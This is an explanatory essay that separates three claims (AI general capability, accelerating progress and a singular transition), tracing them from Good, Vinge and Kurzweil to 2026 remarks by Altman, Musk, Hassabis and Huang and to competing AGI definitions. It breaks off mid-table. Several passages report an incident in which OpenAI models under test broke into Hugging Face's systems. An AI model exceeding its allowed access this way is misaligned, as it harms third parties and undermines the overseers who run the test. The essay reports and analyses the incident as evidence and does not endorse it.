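# General AI capability, accelerating progress and the singularity: how to tell the three claims apart

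## Three ideas, their names and their origins

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers to a kind of AI system, accelerating progress to a trend in AI development, and the technological singularity, in its usual sense, to a break in history. Evidence that settles a question about one can leave questions about the other two unanswered. People often treat the three as one idea. Many who expect one also expect the others, and the word "singularity" has at various times covered everything from rapid growth to the arrival of machines cleverer than people.

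General capability is the ability of one AI system to perform well over a broad range of cognitive tasks. It is a level that a system has on a given date, regardless of what earlier systems could do or how quickly they followed one another. AGI usually means general capability at or above the human level, though definitions differ on how broad, reliable and independent of human help the system must be. Superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive domains, is also a level, regardless of how quickly AI reaches it.

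Acceleration is a property of a series of measurements over time, such as test scores or computing power per dollar, so no single system can show it. It takes at least three measurements to show that growth has sped up, because two give only one growth rate, with nothing to compare it to.

The singular transition claim is that one bounded period or event divides history into a human-led past and a superintelligent future. *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012) describes the technological singularity as an event or phase that radically changes civilization, without specifying how long it would last. Because the claim is about the overall shape of history, a present-day measurement can count for or against it only when combined with further premises.

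### Level, growth rate and two senses of "accelerating"

Suppose an index of some AI ability starts at 100 and someone reads it once a year. Here are four ways it might rise.

| Index | Yearly gains | Yearly growth rates |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 110, 120, 130 | 10, 10, 10 | 10%, 9.1%, 8.3% |
| 100, 120, 142, 166 | 20, 22, 24 | 20%, 18.3%, 16.9% |
| 100, 110, 121, 133 | 10, 11, 12 | 10%, 10%, 10% |
| 100, 110, 132, 172 | 10, 22, 40 | 10%, 20%, 30% |

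In everyday speech, progress accelerates when each year brings a bigger gain than the last, as in every row except the top one. In the stricter sense, progress accelerates only when the growth rate itself rises, as in the bottom row alone. The series 100, 110, 121 is steady exponential growth, and its gains get bigger only because each is 10% of a larger number. In the series 100, 120, 142, the gains grow even though the growth rate falls. Rising yearly gains therefore don't show that growth is even exponential, let alone faster.

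The doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. It is about 7.3 years at 10% annual growth, 3.8 years at 20% and 2.6 years at 30%. Steady exponential growth keeps it constant, so a shrinking doubling time is a quick sign of acceleration in the strict sense.

We also cannot infer the level from the pace. If human-level performance is 160 on this index, the series that adds 10 points a year reaches it after six years, the one that grows at a steady 10% reaches it after five, and the one that speeds up reaches it within three. An observer who sees only the finished system cannot tell which path led to it.

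### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The idea of acceleration is older than computers. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, find it in the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction to a general "Law of Acceleration". Adams later extended the law to thought and expected the curve of progress to look like a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest.

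The word "singularity" entered the discussion through *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), Ulam's obituary of his friend and fellow mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation about "the ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in how people live, which gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. Later writers often quote the sentence as von Neumann's own words, but it is Ulam's summary of an undated conversation. It describes acceleration and a break in history but does not mention intelligent machines.

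The idea of machines that design better machines comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better ones. He wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind, so the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make.

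Good's argument starts from a level of capability and ends in a runaway process. By his definition, the machine beats every human at every intellectual task, so it also beats every human at designing machines. The definition does not guarantee that each generation can improve on itself by enough, and quickly enough, to keep the process going. Good's much-quoted sentences leave that premise unstated. Many quotations also stop at the last invention and omit his condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century.

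*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) combined Good's idea of an ultraintelligent machine with von Neumann's term "singularity". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, had already published the idea in 1983, according to Fisher and Severini. In the 1993 paper he predicted the imminent creation of entities with greater than human intelligence, by four possible routes: computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He compared the coming change to the rise of human life on Earth, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

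Vinge also saw that he and von Neumann meant different things. He thought von Neumann was "still thinking of normal progress", whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence essential. Without it, he wrote, people would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". In his view, then, fast progress alone would not amount to a singularity. All three ideas appear in his paper, in different roles. He bases his predicted date on the growth of computer hardware, which he called "amazingly steady". Superhuman intelligence is the cause, and the end of the human era is the consequence.

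The inventor Ray Kurzweil returned the focus to the growth curve. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) describes a law that covers any evolutionary process, and he counts technology as one. He argues that each stage uses the methods of the stage before it, so progress compounds. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, it also attracts more resources, which raises the rate of compounding. Any particular method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually reaches its limit, but another replaces it and growth continues.

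Kurzweil switches between the two senses of acceleration. He held that the rate of progress doubles every decade, and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring on the order of 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2001. (Counting each of the ten decades at its final rate gives 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years.) A rate that doubles every decade is growing exponentially, which is acceleration only in the everyday sense. Kurzweil also held that the acceleration was itself growing, but the 20,000-year figure does not depend on that claim.

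His data on computing are a better case. He plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, on a scale where steady exponential growth makes a straight line, and the line bent upwards. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. These are annual growth rates of roughly 26%, 41% and 100%. If one accepts his choice of machines, this is acceleration in the strict sense, but it is acceleration in speed per dollar, which is little indication of how broadly capable any of the machines was.

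Kurzweil called the Singularity a rupture in human history but insisted that growth rates stay finite throughout. He thought very steep growth would look like a rupture to people who had not enhanced their own minds. *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, defines the Singularity as "a future period" of very rapid and deep change. The chapter credits von Neumann with observing both acceleration and singularity, but it explains the singularity by noting that exponential growth starts unnoticed and then turns explosive. On that reading, the singularity is part of the same exponential curve as the acceleration. Kurzweil expected machines to surpass human intelligence, but he thought people would merge with them, so that civilization would remain human, whereas Vinge had expected the human era to end.

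### Three schools and nine meanings

In a 2007 blog post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, sorted the competing views into three schools of thought. He gave each a modest "core" claim and a bolder "strong" one.

| School and main advocates | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change (Kurzweil) | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so one can predict with fair precision when AI and other technologies will arrive. |
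| Event Horizon (Vinge) | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind from the past. | Predicting a smarter mind takes a mind at least as smart, so the future beyond that point is absolutely unpredictable. |
| Intelligence Explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence closes a feedback loop. | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size on average, and intelligence surges to a superhuman level before it meets physical limits. |

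Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. If advances in technology speed up further advances, technology may improve on human intelligence sooner than people expect. Smarter minds would then make the future stranger and speed up technology further.

The strong claims do not combine so well, and his example was Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Suppose a forecaster assumes that AI will pass human intelligence some decades before 2099, and then extends the Moore's law curve to predict computers in 2099. The forecast contradicts the strong Event Horizon claim because it predicts what superhuman minds will have built. It also contradicts the strong Intelligence Explosion claim, because the curve records how fast human engineers worked, and by then designers that think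 at the speed of transistors would be doing the work and would not keep to that pace.

Yudkowsky did not spell out how Event Horizon and Intelligence Explosion conflict, but a surge to superintelligence is a definite prediction about a period that is unpredictable under strong Event Horizon. This conflict seems milder than the others, because someone could consistently predict how capable such minds will become without predicting what they will do.

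He also wrote that Vinge coined the word. That is wrong if "coined" means first used in print, since Ulam's memoir appeared 25 years before Vinge's earliest statement. Vinge's contribution was to apply the word to superhuman intelligence.

Yudkowsky kept his list short by admitting only theses with premises and a conclusion. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, collected every meaning he could find in the literature and reached nine. Six of them concern growth:

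- accelerating change
- technology that improves itself
- an intelligence explosion
- a crisis that growing complexity brings on
- infinite progress in finite time, which Sandberg thought few people, if any, found plausible
- the inflexion point at which growth stops speeding up and begins to slow

The last of these is nearly the opposite of what most people mean by a singularity, and Yudkowsky had dismissed it as a definition with no argument behind it. The remaining three meanings are the emergence of superintelligence, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, and a phase transition to a new form of organisation, for instance when artificial minds succeed human ones.

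One of Sandberg's models describes a transition without acceleration in either sense of the word. In it, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises in a straight line from a very low start. For a long time people notice little, because they are poor at telling apart levels of ability far below their own. Then the machines pass through the fairly narrow human range and keep improving at the same yearly rate. To human observers this looks like a sudden leap. Sandberg called this model a "linear singularity".

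Sandberg noted that some critics had already proposed dropping the term because it had so many meanings. AISafety.info, which publishes introductory articles on AI risk, reports that people who work on AI alignment no longer use the term much.

### AGI, a name from elsewhere

Yudkowsky's three schools don't include general capability because each school is a theory about how the future will go, whereas general capability is something that a particular system has or lacks. Someone can argue that a system on sale today is an AGI, or that it falls well short, without holding any view about exponential curves or the end of the human era. The nearest entry in Sandberg's list is the emergence of superintelligence, but that concerns a much higher level of capability and treats reaching it as a historical event.

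The name "artificial general intelligence" also has a separate origin, in a paper about arms races, Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997). Gubrud feared that fully automated factories and armies would make any confrontation between equal powers unstable, and he needed a term for machines that could take over the work of human brains generally. He defined advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that match or exceed the brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could serve in almost any industrial or military role that would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to be conscious or resemble the brain. He discussed the "technological singularity" separately, citing Vinge, as an idea that arises if such systems could also help to improve themselves.

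The term became common among researchers only in the 2000s, when Shane Legg, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin took it up, and Goertzel and Pennachin made it the title of a book they edited. Gubrud had already noted a difficulty with the idea. He doubted that real systems would ever be equivalent to humans, and thought they would more likely develop through "varied and unexpected forms" and bypass human equivalence.

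## How to tell which idea a claim is about

"AI is taking off" could be a claim about what today's systems can do, about how fast they are improving, or about a turning point in history. Four questions usually settle which, and it helps to ask them in this order:

1. What is the subject of the sentence: a system, a trend or a period of history?
2. What quantity does the speaker say is changing?
3. Does the speaker assert a threshold, a rate or an event?
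4. What observation would show the claim false?

| | General capability | Acceleration | Singular transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | One system on a given date | A series of measurements | A period of history |
| Quantity | Range of tasks and standard of work | Growth rate of a named measure | Whether people or superintelligent systems lead |
| Assertion | A threshold | A rate | An event, or a period with a before and an after |
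| False if | The system fails tasks inside the stated range | The growth rate stays level or falls | The stated period ends and people still lead |

Identifying a claim's subject comes first because it rules out most of the irrelevant evidence. The word "AI" can be ambiguous, since it may refer to one system or to a whole field. A quick check is to replace "AI" with a model's name. "AI can now do a paralegal's job" still makes sense with that change, so it is a claim about a system. "AI is improving faster than ever" is usually about a series of systems, so no single model's name fits.

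The word "progress" alone doesn't specify a quantity. It could mean test scores, computing power per dollar or company revenue, and one of these can speed up while another slows down. The evidence to look for also depends on whether the claim is about a threshold, a rate or an event. A claim about a threshold calls for evidence of whether a system has reached it, a claim about a rate calls for growth measured several times, and a claim about an event calls for a date range with the world different before and after it.

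If the speaker would accept no observation as a refutation, it is more useful to ask what they meant than to argue. Many sentences also contain two claims. For example, "AGI will arrive by 2030 and set off an intelligence explosion" combines a dated forecast about a level of capability with a theory about what reaching that level would cause. The forecast could come true even if the theory is wrong.

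### Words that mix the ideas

Four words account for much of the confusion.

| Word | What people use it for | How to split it |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Anything fast, whether or not its growth rate is constant | Ask what is growing, how long it takes to double, and whether that time is shrinking |
| Takeoff | The arrival of human-level AI, the climb beyond it, or the speed of the climb | Ask what level systems have reached, and separately how fast they are improving |
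| Superintelligence | The level itself; loosely, the age in which such systems exist | Name the system and the domains, and treat the age as a separate claim |
| Singularity | Any of the nine meanings that Sandberg collected | Get the speaker's meaning, then put that through the four questions |

Two newer terms were meant to avoid these problems, but they introduce others. One is "transformative AI", which Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a bigger one. Because the definition is about effects, a fairly narrow system could qualify if it changed enough of the economy, and a very general one could fail to qualify if few firms adopted it. Readers can separate the ideas in the term by asking what the systems can do, how widely people use them, how much output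 or daily life changes as a result, and over how many years.

A piece of evidence may bear on only some of these parts. Fortune (2026) describes the real interest rate, meaning interest after inflation, as a clean signal of AGI. The economist Basil Halperin's rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of economic growth should add about a percentage point to real rates. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them higher rates. By that rule, real rates would be near 10% if growth of 10% were coming, and they are not. They have risen by three or four points since 2021, and Halperin attributes some of that to data centre spending by the largest cloud companies. The current level is decent evidence that investors do not expect explosive growth soon, but only weak evidence about whether some system is an AGI, because a general system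 might spread slowly and investors might be wrong.

"Powerful AI" combines several abilities. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, used the term in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) for a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. In his description, the system can also use a computer as a remote worker would, carry out tasks lasting days or weeks on its own, and direct robots and laboratory equipment. Its owner can run millions of copies, each working at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. Each item needs to be checked separately, because they could arrive years apart. The number of copies depends on the supply of chips as much as on the model. Working speed is easy to confuse with the speed of progress, but a system that works at 100 times human speed could go a decade without becoming more capable.

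### Altman in 2025 and 2026

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has made claims of all three kinds, sometimes within a few lines. In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, he wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." This describes an event, so on its face it is a claim about a transition. But an event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, so Altman might have meant that nobody can turn back, or that nobody can see ahead, as in Yudkowsky's Event Horizon school. The second reading fits badly, since he went on to forecast systems with novel insights in 2026 and, more tentatively, robots doing real-world tasks in 2027.

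The following week Fortune (2025) took the phrase to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself. Altman had made a weaker claim, that existing tools would help researchers build better AI. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and said that it differed from an AI system updating its own code with full autonomy.

Elsewhere in the essay, "Humanity is close to building digital superintelligence" is a forecast about a level of capability. He supports his remark that ChatGPT is in some sense already more powerful than any human who has ever lived by saying that hundreds of millions of people rely on it. The remark sounds like a claim about capability, but that reason is about reach, and a search engine could meet the same standard. His report that scientists are two or three times more productive with AI describes a gain in output, which could happen once and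 never repeat. He is right that progress would be much faster if researchers could do a decade's work in a year, but this describes a single jump to a tenfold pace and doesn't show whether the pace would keep rising.

Altman wrote that the rate of technological progress will "keep accelerating", and later that technological progress is exponential and "one smooth curve". These statements conflict in the strict sense of acceleration but are consistent in the everyday sense, where only the yearly gains have to grow. He probably meant the everyday sense.

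Altman held that the singularity "happens bit by bit" as wonders become routine. This is a transition claim without a specific event, and it is hard to say what would refute it. The claim would fit a 2035 in which life looks astonishing, but also one in which life looks ordinary, because he said the wonders would become routine. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) noticed the same problem in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*: on Altman's account, people could treat each new capability as another sign that the transformation has arrived.

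The forecasts with dates are easier to test, if one checks the original wording. He wrote that 2027 "may see the arrival" of robots that perform physical tasks, but The Indian Express reported that he had predicted such robots would be commonplace by then. A few working robots would confirm what he wrote but not the newspaper's version.

A year later, on a podcast released on 25 July 2026, Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity," and added, "This is the moment." He was again describing a period of history, but this time he named no quantity and gave no test. According to The Indian Express, he also said that AI had followed an exponential curve with no single tipping point, so by "the moment" he seems to have meant a stretch of years. He was probably restating the gentle version from 2025.

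Reporters had to supply their own definitions of the singularity, and these differed. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) defines it as the threshold at which the technology can improve itself and sets off rapid progress. Quiroz-Gutierrez defines it as AI that surpasses humans. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* defines it as the threshold beyond which humans cannot predict the technology's advance. Readers could therefore interpret the same seven-word statement differently depending on the outlet.

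### Musk, Hassabis, Brockman and Huang

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and now its competitor, posted "We are in the Singularity" the same month. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that he was replying to a post about recent AI advances, including an incident in which OpenAI models under test had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Live Science adds that he pointed to mathematics problems that AI had solved for the first time. Musk was making a claim about a period of history based on what particular systems did. To support it, he would need a reason to think these feats mark the start of a new period rather than continue a long run of progress.

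Musk had also reached the conclusion before most of that evidence existed. *The Gentle Singularity; The Fast Takeoff* (prinz, 2026), a post dated 10 January 2026, noted that he had recently said we have entered the singularity. The July incident therefore cannot have persuaded him.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was more cautious. He closed Google's developer conference in May 2026 by saying that we are "at the foothills of the singularity", which suggests that the singularity lies ahead. But a few hours later he told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, that he takes the word to mean "the era that we're in". Taken literally, that makes the claim true whatever happens. McDowell (2026) reports a third version from June, in which Hassabis said that in ten years people will realise that this period was the foothills.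 That prediction could be wrong, but nobody can check it until the mid-2030s.

Hassabis was much more definite without the metaphor. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he broadly expects AGI around 2030, possibly in 2029, which is a claim about when AI will reach a level of capability. He said only that self-improvement is "soft" so far, meaning that coding agents make engineers more productive. He has also said that AGI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, ten times faster, which would be a hundred times the average pace of change. This is a claim about effects and does not follow from the 2030 date. He told Axios that some of his wording was deliberately "a little bit provocative" because he wanted governments and economists to prepare.

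In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there." This is a claim about general capability, because "there" refers to a threshold he thinks AI has reached. It implies nothing about the pace of progress or the future of civilisation. Before anyone can test the claim, he has to say which system he means and which definition of AGI it meets.

A claim by Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, shows how much can depend on that definition. Jacobs (2026), in *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise*, describes Huang's interview in March with the podcaster Lex Fridman. Fridman proposed that an AGI would be able to start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Huang answered, "I think it's now", and pointed out that Fridman hadn't said the company must last forever. He also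 put the odds of 100,000 current agents building Nvidia at zero. He was claiming that an AI system might have a brief commercial success, which is much less than most people would take the headline to mean.

Duprey (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang Declares “AGI Has Arrived”* that Huang made the declaration again in September, in a post on X about OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra and the Nvidia chips that trained it. He had based his earlier declaration on the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. To compare the two, a reader would need to know whether he used the same threshold for AGI both times.

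Jensen Huang also spent much of 2026 dismissing dramatic predictions. TechRadar's *'Don't be a doomer'* reports that he said in January that no researcher has any reasonable ability to create "god AI". In July he told Axios (2026) that the idea of AI ending humanity was "complete nonsense". TechCentral.ie's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang calls fear of mass job losses* (2026) reports that he also called the fear of mass unemployment absurd. By September, after an Anthropic employee had resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, he put the chance of the world ending in 2030 at zero, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says there’s ‘0% chance’ that world will end* (2026).

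Huang's remarks don't quite contradict what he said about AGI, and they don't quite deny the singularity. "God AI" is a far higher level than the AGI he described in the Fridman interview, which could run a company, so he can affirm one and deny the other. Extinction and mass unemployment are possible consequences of a transition, but a transition could happen without them. Altman expects superintelligence to make the world richer, and Kurzweil expected people to merge with it, so Huang's remarks are not a rebuttal of either view.

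### Do the replies answer the claims?

In *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (University of Sydney, 2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter reply to Altman. They write that the term has a precise meaning, which they take from Vinge: machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and improves itself so rapidly that people can no longer predict or control it. Sandberg's list shows that the meaning is not settled, and Vinge himself allowed that enhanced human brains could also lead to a singularity. Still, their definition is a reasonable choice, and they argue that current AI meets neither of its conditions.

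On self-improvement, Riemer and Peter argue that a language model's weights, the numbers that are set in training and determine its behaviour, stay fixed once training ends. The model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so. This refutes the idea that a model rewrites itself as it runs, but it is a much weaker argument against recursive self-improvement in Good's sense, in which a machine designs a better successor and need not change itself. Riemer and Peter accept that models already generate training data and write code for the systems around them, but answer that people start every such loop. That point is more relevant, but Altman had already conceded as much in 2025 when he called the process larval.

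The article also objects to the word "surpass". It argues that human intelligence depends on having a body and needs, so people and machines can't be ranked on a single scale. If this is right, it undermines any claim that relies on such a scale. It doesn't undermine claims about particular tasks, and the article makes one itself when it says that AI outperforms nearly everyone at drafting a contract. Nor does it undermine the idea of superintelligence, which requires a comparison in each domain but no overall scale. As a reply to Altman, the article works best as a complaint about vocabulary. He used a word that many readers associate with runaway machines for something he thinks will feel manageable.

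Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, goes about it differently. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, complains that none of the executives has defined the term, and then tries several definitions in turn:

- If the singularity means that technology has escaped human control, he answers that people can still switch it off.
- If it means that people have merged with AI through brain interfaces, which he takes from an interview with Kurzweil, that plainly hasn't happened.
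- If it means that nobody can see into the future, he doubts that we are there yet, though he offers little argument.
- If it means machines far beyond any human, as in Good's paper, he cites ten tasks from a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. By his own count, current AI can do no more than two.

This is close to what the four questions recommend, and the replies about control and brain interfaces match their definitions well. The ten tasks, which include writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries, are a fair test of a level of capability. Failing them would refute the claim that Good's ultraintelligent machine exists, but Altman's essay placed superintelligence in the future, so the failures do not refute him. Marcus also points out that employers are rehiring people after AI-related cuts, but that concerns costs and adoption more than any definition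 of the singularity. Like Altman, he doubts that there will ever be a single "magic moment".

Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, told Live Science that the break-in resulted from incompetent security, that engineers build secure test environments all the time, and that nothing about the episode was evidence of superintelligence or the singularity. His objection directly counters Musk, who had cited such incidents, but it is less clear that it applies to Altman. Reporters presented Altman's podcast remarks alongside the break-in, but the remarks quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, ABC News and The Indian Express don't mention it. The Indian Express reports that he was answering a question about what drives technology executives.

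Crowcroft also accepted more of the self-improvement claim than his tone suggests. He said that the point at which AI improvements come mainly from using AI to code and optimise itself is "slowly arriving", then added that people have always used tools to make better tools, from flint to compilers (programs that translate code for a machine to run). His examples show that using tools to improve tools need not lead to runaway progress, but people did the designing in every earlier case, so the examples can't rule it out for AI.

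Marcus and Crowcroft also both attribute the claims to salesmanship. According to Futurism's *Gary's Jawed*, Marcus had earlier criticized the 2025 essay on the same grounds, saying that Altman kept making bigger promises that were harder to keep. A commercial motive is a good reason to check a claim carefully, but it does not help to identify which idea the claim is about or show that the claim is false.

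### Two common errors

A common mistake is to answer a claim about the speed of progress with a failed capability test. Live Science reports that in July 2026 the best model scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI, a test of learning unfamiliar tasks on which people score close to 100%. That is strong evidence against the claim that AI matches people at everything, but it is no evidence against the claim that progress is speeding up, because the previous year's score could have been 29% or 3%. (On ARC Prize's like-for-like scoring, GPT-6 Astra more than doubled the figure within six weeks.) People make the reverse mistake when they answer a failed test with "it will pass next year". They may be right, but they are conceding that the system falls short today.

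The other is to treat a striking incident as evidence of a transition. An incident can show that a system did something at least once, and it may show that its owners had not contained it. It supports a transition only to the extent that it would be more likely during one than otherwise. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance that a transition is under way and, with invented numbers, that a break-in of this kind has a 60% chance of happening in a year of transition and a 50% chance in an ordinary year of capable models and careless testing. The break-in should then raise their estimate from 10% to about 12%. If careful testing reduced the chance in an ordinary year to 5%, the same break-in should raise it to about 57%. Crowcroft's point about security therefore matters a great deal, but it only removes the evidence for a transition and leaves the claim about as likely as it was before the incident.

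Another way to judge an incident is to write down beforehand what would count as a singularity. Brian Jackson, a research director at the advisory firm Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would involve an AI that people could no longer control, that set its own goals and that could sustain itself. He said the models had crossed a boundary, but they were pursuing a task that people had assigned, and OpenAI could still shut them down. One can dispute his criteria, but at least a different incident could have met them.

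The feeling of living at a turning point is also poor evidence. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, told Live Science that an exponential curve looks impossibly steep ahead and flat behind from any point on it. If an ability doubles every year, then in any year, whether 1990 or 2026, it is about a thousand times greater than it was ten years earlier and will be 1,024 times greater ten years later. Altman, who said "This is the moment," had made the same observation a year earlier in *The Gentle Singularity*.

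## How to check a claim that AI has become general

The sentence "This system is an AGI" leaves out most of what a tester needs to know. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three things unspecified: which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort. A tester has to specify these and also decide how reliable the system must be and how much human help it may have.

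### What a tester has to decide

The choice of tasks usually affects the result most. A tester might pick paid work, exam questions, puzzles that nobody has seen before, or all of these. The tester also has to decide whether to include physical tasks, since a language model can't make a bed and people disagree about whether that should count against it.

"Human-level" means little without a specified comparison group. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that the term cannot define AGI because people differ so much in ability, schooling and access to tools that it has no fixed reference point. This seems too pessimistic for practical purposes, because a tester can choose a group and measure it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a baseline from about 500 members of the public, whom the testers did not select for skill at puzzles. The result holds only for that group.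 For example, a system could draft contracts better than the median member of the public but worse than every practising lawyer.

Reliability matters because one success shows only that a system can sometimes do a task. Errors also add up over a long job. If a system gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will finish a 20-step job without a mistake only about 36% of the time.

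Autonomy depends on how much of the work a person did, such as splitting the job into pieces or catching mistakes. Aguilera Briones thinks a definition of AGI has to state whether it requires autonomy, though it doesn't have to require it. Otherwise two testers can watch the same performance and disagree about whether it meets the definition.

Judging by ARC Prize's figures, cost is not as simple a measure as it looks. ARC Prize paid participants $115 for a session of about nine games, or $12.78 per game before bonuses. It also calculated that the electricity to power a human brain would cost about 0.067 cents per game. The first figure is about 19,000 times the second, so a machine could be far cheaper than a person by the first measure and far more expensive by the second.

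### The main definitions

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). To test whether a system meets this definition, someone would have to list occupations, weight them by economic value, and compare the system with the people who do those jobs. Aguilera Briones notes that the definition doesn't specify where an occupation begins and ends, what quality of work counts, how much supervision is acceptable, or what limits apply to cost and time. The quoted wording also doesn't exclude physical work. The nearest existing test is probably GDPval, OpenAI's set of tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output.

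The most mathematical definition comes from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who published it in 2007. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) summarises it as an agent's capacity to achieve goals across diverse environments. Legg and Hutter turned this into a score for an agent π:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could in principle simulate and that gives the agent rewards. V is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simpler environments count for more. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. An agent has to do well in many different environments to get a high score.

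Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because there are infinitely many environments and no general method for finding the shortest program. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects as infeasible any definition of AGI that covers everything computable. It also explains that Legg and Hutter preferred the name "universal intelligence" because they thought human intelligence "far too limited" to be the standard. Their formula has no threshold for human-level intelligence, so even an exact score would rank two agents without showing whether either was an AGI.

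François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI tests, objects to measuring skill. With enough data, a developer can train a system to do well at a known task, so a high score may reflect only how much practice the system has had. Chollet instead defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. By this definition, a child who plays decent chess after fifty games could be more intelligent than a program that plays excellent chess after a million. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs his tests, accordingly counts a system as an AGI if it can learn "any skill a human can" with no more effort than a person needs. A tester therefore needs to give the system unfamiliar tasks and measure how much experience it uses to learn them.

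In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold with a grid. One side is the level of performance, and the other is whether the system is narrow or general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they first compared nine earlier definitions and case studies and drew several principles from them. Under these principles, testers judge a system by what it can do, regardless of how it does it. The system doesn't need consciousness or a body. It also doesn't need to have been deployed, because legal or ethical concerns might prevent that however capable it is.

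| Level | Standard | Narrow systems in 2023 | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri, Alexa | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
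| Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

A general system, in this scheme, performs a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Aguilera Briones reports that the label "Competent AGI" comes closest to what most people had previously meant by AGI. Morris and colleagues rated the best language models as Competent at some tasks, such as writing short essays, but as Emerging AGI overall. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) is therefore only half right when it reports that the grid classed the systems of the day as competent narrow AI and not as any level of AGI. Using the grid takes a lot of data, because a tester has to know how skilled adults perform on every task to work out a percentile.

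*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a usable test. Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, whose objections to Altman and Musk came up earlier. The paper defines AGI as an AI whose mental skills are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its tests follow Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists built from about a century of human test results. Each of ten domains is worth 10%, and only a total of 100% counts as AGI.

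| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
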